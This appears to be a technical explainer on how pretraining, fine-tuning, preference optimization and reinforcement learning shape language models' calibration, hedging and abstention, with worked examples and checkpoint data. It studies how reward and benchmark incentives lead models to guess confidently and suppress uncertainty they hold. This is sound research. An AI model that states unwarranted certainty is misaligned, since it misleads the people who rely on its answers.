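# Which stages of training teach language models to suppress uncertainty

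## What expressed uncertainty is and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It may answer a factual question wrongly, and often the reader's only warning is in the reply itself. Expressed uncertainty is anything in a reply that tells the reader the answer may be wrong. Chatbots have tended to express little of it. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this test ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Developers train language models in several stages, and researchers disagree about which stage leads them to express so little uncertainty.

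### Four ways to answer one question

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A model can get it right in more than one manner, or decline:

- "It's Nouakchott." This is a plain statement, with no marker of certainty or uncertainty.
- "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." The opening phrase is a strengthener, which raises the stated certainty.
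- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." Here the opening phrase is a weakener, which lowers it.
- "I don't know." This is an abstention.

An automatic grader would mark every reply that names Nouakchott as correct, but people treat those replies very differently depending on their wording. Zhou and colleagues showed each of 25 participants in the United States 106 questions about national capitals, chosen so that few people would know the answers. Each question came with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent named Marvin, cut off before the city. Participants chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer themselves. They relied on strengtheners such as "I'm certain" 89.4% of the time, on plain statements 86.3% and on weakeners 9.5%. Participants therefore relied on plain statements almost as often as on expressions of certainty. Milder phrases split the participants,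 with 68% relying on "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 44% on "I think it's".

Further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback, winning a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones, people learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and averaged 97% accuracy over the game. Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. They averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when the markers were reliable. Needless hedging had a less lasting effect. A group that saw five right answers with weakeners fell to 66% but recovered to 98%.

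These are small experiments on trivia, and participants in the first one never saw an actual answer. The rates also vary between studies. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar task with bilingual speakers and found that the reliance rate for English strengtheners was about 66%. They too found that people rely on plain statements, even more than on strengtheners.

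More hedging is not always better. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which replies with phrases like "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy. Hedges help when they accompany answers that are likely to be wrong, so how well a model can hedge depends on what information it has about its own errors.

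### Three kinds of confidence

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, called its token-probability confidence. Chat users do not see this value. Verbalized confidence is a level, usually a number, that the model states about its own answer, as in "I am 80% sure". Abstention is a behaviour, in which the model declines to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that such signals are not interchangeable and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

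An invented example shows how. A model answers ten questions, five easy and five hard.

| Questions | Right answers | Token-probability confidence | Verbalized confidence | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy | 4 of 5 | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| Five hard | 1 of 5 | 20% | 70% | 0 |

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The token probabilities in the table are perfectly calibrated, but the stated percentages are not, since the answers at 70% are right only one time in five. The model also never abstained, even on questions where it had a one in five chance of being right.

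Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the mismatch into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With the easy and hard questions as two bins, the stated percentages give:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.8 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.2 − 0.7| = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30

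For the token probabilities, both gaps are zero, and so is the ECE. The ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that papers rarely justify this choice.

AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher stated confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer does in 1, and the two tie in 8, so the AUROC is (16 + 8/2)/25 = 0.80. The token probabilities put the answers in the same order, so their AUROC is also 0.80.

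A model can rank its answers well and still be badly overconfident, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Raising them all by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but may increase ECE. Conversely, if the model stated 50% for every answer, its ECE would drop to 0, because half the answers are right, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5 and its stated confidence would no longer help anyone find the errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report both measures for this reason in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. A third measure, the Brier score, responds to both poor calibration and poor ranking. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The token probabilities score 0.16, while the model's stated percentages score 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would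 get by stating 50% for every answer.

Real models' stated confidence also bunches at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured token probabilities, stated confidence and abstention on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. The researchers had rescaled the token probabilities using a separate set of questions to lower their ECE, but this does not explain the difference, because rescaling preserves the order of the confidences and so does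 not change AUROC. Other comparisons have favoured stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies with each result and finds that which signal is better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

### What it takes to suppress uncertainty

To suppress uncertainty, a model must have usable information about its own likely error and leave it out of the reply. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates self-knowledge, the ability to recognize what one does and does not know, from self-expression, the ability to express that knowledge faithfully. The survey rightly treats "I don't know" as a product of self-knowledge, but a model could have the self-knowledge and still not produce the words.

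The invented model above suppresses uncertainty if it answers its five hard questions without hedging, because its token probabilities already separate those questions from the easy ones. Suppose another model puts 95% of its probability on Nouadhibou, a port city in Mauritania, and replies "It's Nouadhibou." That answer is false, but the model had little uncertainty to suppress. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls a reply faithful when the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. By that standard, the Nouadhibou reply is faithful and the unhedged answers to the hard questions are not. The first model needs to use the information already in its token probabilities, while the second needs better knowledge of Mauritania or of its own reliability.

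Some evidence suggests that the signal exists and can affect behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues recorded models' confidence on questions they had to answer, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. Both the token probabilities and the stated confidence from the earlier round predicted which questions a model would decline. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time even when urged to be cautious.

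A low token probability does not by itself prove suppression, because probability attaches to a string of words and one answer can be worded in many ways. "Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott" share the probability between them, so each may have a low probability even when the model strongly favours the city. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) discusses this problem and concludes that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model report it explicitly. That advice assumes that the reported probability is calibrated, which may or may not be true after later training.

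### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of web text, books, code and scientific papers. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The objective rewards matching the text, including any hedges in it, and has no separate term for truth. The resulting model is called a base model.

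The training data for a base model can include more than ordinary human writing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training step for a family of open models. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the models went through a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion more, in which the team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Comparing a base model like these with the model later trained from it therefore does not cleanly separate human writing from the style of an AI assistant.

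Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whose main form is instruction tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on example prompts with good replies, which are far fewer than the documents used in pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes these examples as curated dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. SFT trains the model to imitate the replies, so it learns their tone along with their content.

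In preference optimization, raters, who may be people or other models, pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Both methods favour replies that raters like, so accuracy counts to the extent that raters notice and value it. Zhou and colleagues trace overconfident wording to this stage.

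Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. It uses problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The model generates several attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training then makes the correct attempts more likely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went straight from SFT to RLVR. It explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt the developers had, so they did not need a reward model, whose errors might mislead the training. The standard reward depends only on correctness, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, regardless of how much confidence the reply expresses.

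Wagner and Abend show how far these objectives can diverge with the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that learns from faithful reports of the tosses should give heads a probability of 60%. A model rewarded for each correct call does best by calling heads every time, which means giving it a probability of 100%. This concentration of probability on fewer answers is called sharpening, and here it improves the model's calls but worsens its estimate of the coin's bias. In practice, developers usually limit the effect by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

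Not every model goes through all of these stages, or in this order. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, had SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. For the largest K2-Horizon model, reinforcement learning came before SFT, and one of its five training domains combined instruction following with abstention. The last stage therefore differs between models, and a result for RLHF may not apply to a model trained without it.

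### Where benchmark scores come in

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to choose data, methods and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Benchmarking is not itself a stage of training, because the scores are not normally used to update the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of benchmarks to guide decisions during pretraining and midtraining, and used evaluations to choose final checkpoints.

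The K2 Team used predicted benchmark scores to choose its pretraining data, and this choice determined how much assistant-style writing the base models would learn from before post-training began. The team compared three mixtures, including one heavy in web text and one heavy in SFT-style data. SFT-style data made up 4.1% of the web-heavy mixture and 13.1% of the SFT-heavy one. In models with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), the SFT-heavy mixture averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks and the web-heavy one 36.6. But for a model with 31.2 billion parameters, the forecast score was higher for the web-heavy mixture (57.4 against 55.1), so the team chose that one.

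Calibration seems to play little part in such choices, judging by what developers publish. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure. Developers may well measure calibration privately. But if they choose by accuracy alone, a checkpoint that has become more overconfident will not rank lower for it.

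## What theory predicts for each training stage

Each stage of training adjusts the model to lower a loss or raise a reward. Mathematical analysis can show what the model would do if training made the loss as low, or the reward as high, as possible. Pretraining favours accurate probabilities, but it does not favour expressing uncertainty in words. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can favour false certainty and fewer abstentions, depending on what they reward.

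### Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so it is large when the model puts nearly all its probability on a different token.

Suppose a group of two-answer questions look alike to the model, and the answer the model rates more likely is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of p, its average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.673 at p = 0.6. The derivative, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.6, so the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

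A real model spreads its probability over many wordings of each answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from tokens to meanings. They define the model's confidence in an answer as the total probability of all the strings that express it, so "Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott" count together. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its loss. One such adjustment is to reduce the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer whenever its confidence in that answer is 70%.

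The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation, so the theory does not predict calibration when the model reasons step by step. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. On common misconceptions, where the text itself is often wrong, a model can match the text and still be overconfident.

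### Why calibrated models still state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a calibrated model must make errors, even if its training text contains none. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. The test for this task draws half its items from the training text, all of them valid, and half at random from the set of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. If m is the share of items that the model misjudges and V is the number of valid texts, then

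error rate when writing ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof treats the two kinds of test error separately. A falsehood that the model wrongly accepts has a weight of 1/(2E) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to the writing errors as to m. The test counts valid texts that the model wrongly rejects at half their frequency in the training text, which again gives a factor of 2. The model gives each of these texts a probability of at most 1/E, so together they receive at most V/E. But a model with a small δ puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does, so whatever the rejected valid texts do not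 receive must go to falsehoods.

Cross-entropy keeps δ small. If we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s and rescale so that the total is still 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. So if δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, and training should make that change.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound, which is that the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus some corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

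The bound uses the birthdays that appear once in the training data to estimate how many never appear, and the model can only guess at those. The model can still get the once-seen birthdays right. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen and errs only on the others. Its error rate almost matches the lower bound.

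The corrections are small for birthdays if the training set is large. One is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, here 2/364, or about half a percentage point. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. With a billion examples it is also about half a point, which leaves a bound of 19% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million examples, this second correction would be 12 points.

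### How the doubt stays out of the words

Suppose someone asks a pretrained model for the birthday of a person whose birthday was not in its training text, and that in this text such questions get a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. A calibrated model has no basis for choosing between dates, so it assigns a probability of 10% to "I don't know" and about 0.25% to each of the 365 dates. When it samples a reply, it gives a date 90% of the time, and that date has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

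No date stands out in the model's probabilities, so anyone who could see them would notice the doubt, but the reader sees only "7 March". The model states the date plainly because it matches its training text, whose writers generally knew the dates they gave. How often "I don't know" appears in that text depends on what the writers knew, not on which facts the text leaves out and the model therefore lacks, so adding abstentions to the text does not remove the errors in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Answering "I don't know" to every unfamiliar name is not a solution either, because the model would then give almost no probability to the dates that do follow such names in the text, and its cross-entropy loss would be very high.

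In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, so the habit of guessing can survive the later stages.

These errors are inevitable only for a model that matches its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never state a falsehood, but it would be poorly calibrated to that text (a large δ). To reduce errors, post-training therefore has to move the model away from the probabilities that pretraining favours. This loss of calibration is not harmful in itself if the probability shifts to abstaining.

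The theorem also doesn't explain some errors, such as the references that models have often invented. Most books and articles are mentioned many times online, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the model poorly retains titles it has already seen.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, applied to example replies. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) therefore predicts that SFT will produce calibrated confidence if the examples represent the task well. But the birthday problem applies here too. If 95% of the example replies state a fact without hedging, the model lowers its loss by doing the same on similar questions, including those it cannot answer. SFT teaches a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer only if the examples include "I don't know" replies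 to questions that the model can recognize as beyond its knowledge.

### Preference optimization has no natural stopping point on a single pair

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model. For each pair of replies, the margin, Δ, measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one:

Δ = ln(new odds of preferred over rejected) − ln(old odds of preferred over rejected)

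A margin of 10 means the odds have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The loss on one pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant that the developer sets.

To find the derivative, write z = βΔ. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the derivative of −ln σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). Multiplying by β gives the derivative with respect to the margin:

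dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

Since σ is positive everywhere, this derivative is negative at every finite margin. Widening the margin therefore always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to pairs about facts that the reference model does not have. The paper argues that the model being trained can keep lowering its loss on these pairs only by exaggerating the lead of its top token, which drives its confidence towards 100%.

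That last step does not follow from the derivative alone, because the margin compares two replies and does not fix the probability of either. If the preferred reply stays at 5% while the rejected one falls from 5% to 0.0005%, the margin rises to 9.2 without the model becoming more confident in the preferred reply. Experiments are needed to show whether the growth leads to confidence in a single answer.

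DPO's push to widen the margin also weakens as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.05 at a margin of zero, −0.027 at 10 and −0.0007 at 50. Developers usually stop after a few epochs (passes through the data), long before the margin could become extreme. Huang and colleagues themselves found one model, Qwen3-8B, whose confidence did not rise uncontrollably under DPO.

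Conflicting labels create a true minimum. Suppose that a share q of raters prefer reply A to reply B and the rest prefer B. The average loss is then −q ln σ(βΔ) − (1 − q) ln σ(−βΔ), which is lowest where σ(βΔ) = q. The best margin is therefore finite:

Δ = (1/β) ln(q/(1 − q))

A modest preference among raters can still have a large effect on the model. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a plain statement to the same answer with a hedge. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the plain version by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. A model that initially used the two versions equally often would end up using the plain one 98% of the time.

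*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name, correctly describes its loss as a simple cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues explain that this loss fits the probability that raters prefer one reply to another. This is a kind of calibration to raters' preferences, but nothing in the loss makes the probability of an answer match the chance that the answer is true.

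DPO's margin starts from the reference model's odds, but its loss depends only on replies that appear in the training pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, as a result, a model trained with DPO can in the worst case drift arbitrarily far from its reference. Other losses have a stopping point. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), which penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which the margin reaches when the odds have grown by a factor of about 148. Any further growth increases the loss. The endless push to widen the margin is therefore a property of DPO's loss and does not apply to all learning from preferences.

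### Reinforcement learning multiplies small differences in reward

If reward is the only term in the objective, the best policy, as in the biased-coin example, puts all its probability on the reply with the highest expected reward, or splits it among replies that tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) stresses that this collapse would happen even if the model explored every reply and the reward were exactly right.

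The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The objective becomes

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(new probability of y / old probability of y)

where r(y) is the expected reward for reply y, and both averages run over the model's own replies. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another must bring no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(new/old) to have the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

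new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(y)/β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof and notes that every reply with some probability before training keeps some afterward. The same formula underlies RLHF and DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the DPO loss comes from solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into a model of how raters choose.

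Suppose that a model faces many questions of a kind it cannot tell apart. Its favourite answer is right on 40% of them and its second choice on 30%. It starts out calibrated, so it gives these answers 40% and 30%, and it abstains the remaining 30% of the time. A right answer earns 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn 0. With β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Reply | Expected reward | Multiplier | Before | After |
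|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite answer | 0.4 | e^4 ≈ 55 | 40% | 78% |
| Second choice | 0.3 | e^3 ≈ 20 | 30% | 21% |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 | 30% | 1% |

The split between the two answers moves from 57:43 to about 78:22, although their accuracy differs by only ten points. The odds of giving the favourite answer rather than abstaining grow about 55-fold. The share of correct replies rises from 25% to 37%, so the model has improved by the measure used in training, but the share of wrong replies also rises, from 45% to 62%.

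The two effects are separate. The shift between answers is sharpening, which makes token-probability confidence too high, since an answer that is right 40% of the time now has a probability of 78%. Abstentions are lost because they earn nothing, while even a poor guess sometimes earns something.

The size of the effect depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the split between the two answers would move only to 60:40, and the odds of giving the favourite answer instead of abstaining would grow by about half. At β = 0.01, the favourite would take more than 99.9% of the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pull towards collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully. Xie and colleagues argue that repeated updates drive even slightly better replies towards near-certainty. Their argument fits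 training without a KL penalty. The method they analyse limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

The formula also predicts that RLVR should reduce abstention without directly discouraging weakeners if the grader checks only the final answer. "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott" then get the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number and the ratio between them doesn't change. A reward model that scores the plain version just 0.1 higher, however, would multiply its odds against the hedged version by 2.7 at β = 0.1. In theory, then, pressure against hedged wording comes mainly from raters' taste. Pressure against abstention comes mainly from right-or-wrong rewards, though raters who dislike "I don't know" would add to it.

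### Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never loses

Like most benchmarks, the reward in the last example gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. An abstention scores 0, so a guess has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, and an equal one otherwise.

Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version. If the model has a finite list of possible answers and one must be right, at least one has a positive chance of being right, so abstaining is always strictly worse than the best guess. Even when the model doesn't know a birthday, guessing a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average.

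A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, which means when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

Below this threshold, the model does better by abstaining. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) An examiner can get the same effect by scoring errors as zero and awarding t points for each abstention, because adding a constant and rescaling converts one scale into the other.

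The invented model, which gets four of five easy questions right and one of five hard ones, shows the effect. The table gives its total score under three policies.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answers all ten | Abstains on the hard five | Abstains on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −40 | −5 | 0 |

No single policy for when to abstain is best for every penalty on wrong answers, so a model can't apply the right policy unless it is given the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question. They call such a question an open rubric.

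Benchmark scores affect a model indirectly, through developers' choices, but a reinforcement learning reward with the same scoring rule changes the weights directly. If wrong answers in the earlier example lose one point, the expected rewards become −0.2 for the favourite answer, −0.4 for the second choice and 0 for abstaining. With β = 0.1, abstention now rises from 30% to 83%. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on the reward.

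However, the penalty also increases sharpening. It doubles the gap in expected reward between the two answers, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the split between them moves to 91:9 instead of 78:22. This model would abstain far more often, but its token probabilities would exaggerate its preference for one answer even more. Whether a developer saw an improvement would therefore depend on which of the two they measured.

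### From ideal models to trained ones

All of these results describe incentives and optima, but a trained model may stop well short of the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody computes a large language model's best policy by listing every reply. Instead, training samples some of the model's replies, rewards them and updates the weights step by step. A reply that the model almost never produces may never be sampled, and so never rewarded. If "I don't know" is very rare after SFT, even a large reward for abstaining may have little effect.

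Nakkiran and colleagues say that they have no reason to expect models to be calibrated after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but that their theory does not rule it out. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, further reinforcement learning slightly lowered a model's calibration error, partly because its accuracy rose.

The largest gap in the theory is how models word their uncertainty. A model that assigns Nouakchott a probability of 40% could write "It's Nouakchott", "I think it's Nouakchott" or "I'm 40% sure it's Nouakchott", and calibrated token probabilities are compatible with all three. Cross-entropy fits stated percentages to those that people wrote, and a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on them. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude verbalized confidence from their theory. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into right, wrong and abstaining, and they acknowledge that this leaves out hedges such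 as "I would guess".

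## Checkpoint comparisons of confidence in token probabilities

Developers of open models often publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. Researchers can ask these checkpoints the same questions and compare the probabilities they assign to their answers. If a wrong answer has a probability of 40% in one checkpoint and 96% in the next, the training between them raised it.

A checkpoint comparison can show that confidence changed during a stage, but not what caused the change. Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 8B, went through SFT on about 940,000 examples, then DPO, then RLVR. The data, the objective and the amount of training all change between checkpoints, and each stage starts with the confidence produced by earlier ones. A rise in confidence between SFT and DPO might therefore come from the DPO loss, the particular preference pairs or more training, and only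 experiments that vary one of these at a time can separate them.

### Early findings and the temperature repair

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI binned GPT-4's answers to part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, by the probability the model gave them, and plotted the accuracy of each bin. For the pretrained model, confidence almost equalled accuracy in every bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they do not show which stage made calibration worse.

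A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found a similar problem in a model trained with RLHF. They largely fixed its calibration on several independent tasks with a simple adjustment, using a temperature (T) of 2.5 throughout. Adjusting the temperature means raising each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. For example, if a model gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 reduces the 97% to 68%. The most likely option stays the same, and the ranking of questions by confidence changes little.

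The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty suggests when adjusting the temperature should reverse the effect of training on token probabilities. Training multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If r rises in proportion to the logarithm of the old probability, the result is the old distribution raised to a power, and a single temperature reverses it exactly. If the reward favours some answers for other reasons, such as their tone, no single temperature can undo the change. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

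Later work gave some support to that warning. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened Llama-70B's token-probability confidence, measured both by ECE and by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Changing only the temperature would have left the ranking almost intact. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, corrected for uneven shifts by predicting a separate temperature for each token, and reported calibration 10–50% better than with earlier correction methods on three benchmarks. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to guide corrections to its post-trained version, also without changing any weights.

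However, raising the temperature does not restore hedging. Zhou and colleagues set it to the maximum, and the models still produced strengtheners more often than weakeners. A developer could therefore correct the token probabilities, which readers don't see, and still leave the wording just as overconfident.

### Confident errors at each stage

Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave at least 95% confidence. Each base model made between 38 and 104 such errors, while the instruction-tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false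 statements rather than faults in the automatic grading.

Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it describes a typical token rather than the whole answer. At the 95% mark, a three-token answer has a total probability of 86%, and an eleven-token sentence has a total probability of 57%.

The researchers followed Tulu 3 through its training stages to see when the errors appeared. Its answers averaged about three tokens at every checkpoint, so differences in length hardly affect this comparison.

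| Checkpoint | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share of all questions answered at 95% or more | Share of those answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 7% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 14% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 24% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 28% | 13% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens. The base model's entropy is equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and the final model's to an even choice among about 7. Confident errors grew at every stage in this family, so no single stage accounts for the increase. SFT multiplied their number by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4, although DPO added the most errors.

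Most of the confident answers were right. The final model gave about four times as many answers at 95% or more as the base model, and its error rate on those answers was about three times as high. An error rate of 13% is less extreme than it sounds, because three tokens at 95% each have a combined probability of only 86%.

A second family, built on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. The count of confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten to twelve tokens, and the many ways of wording a sentence lowered the average probability per token, so the drop does not mean that SFT made the model cautious. When Huang and colleagues moved the threshold to 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

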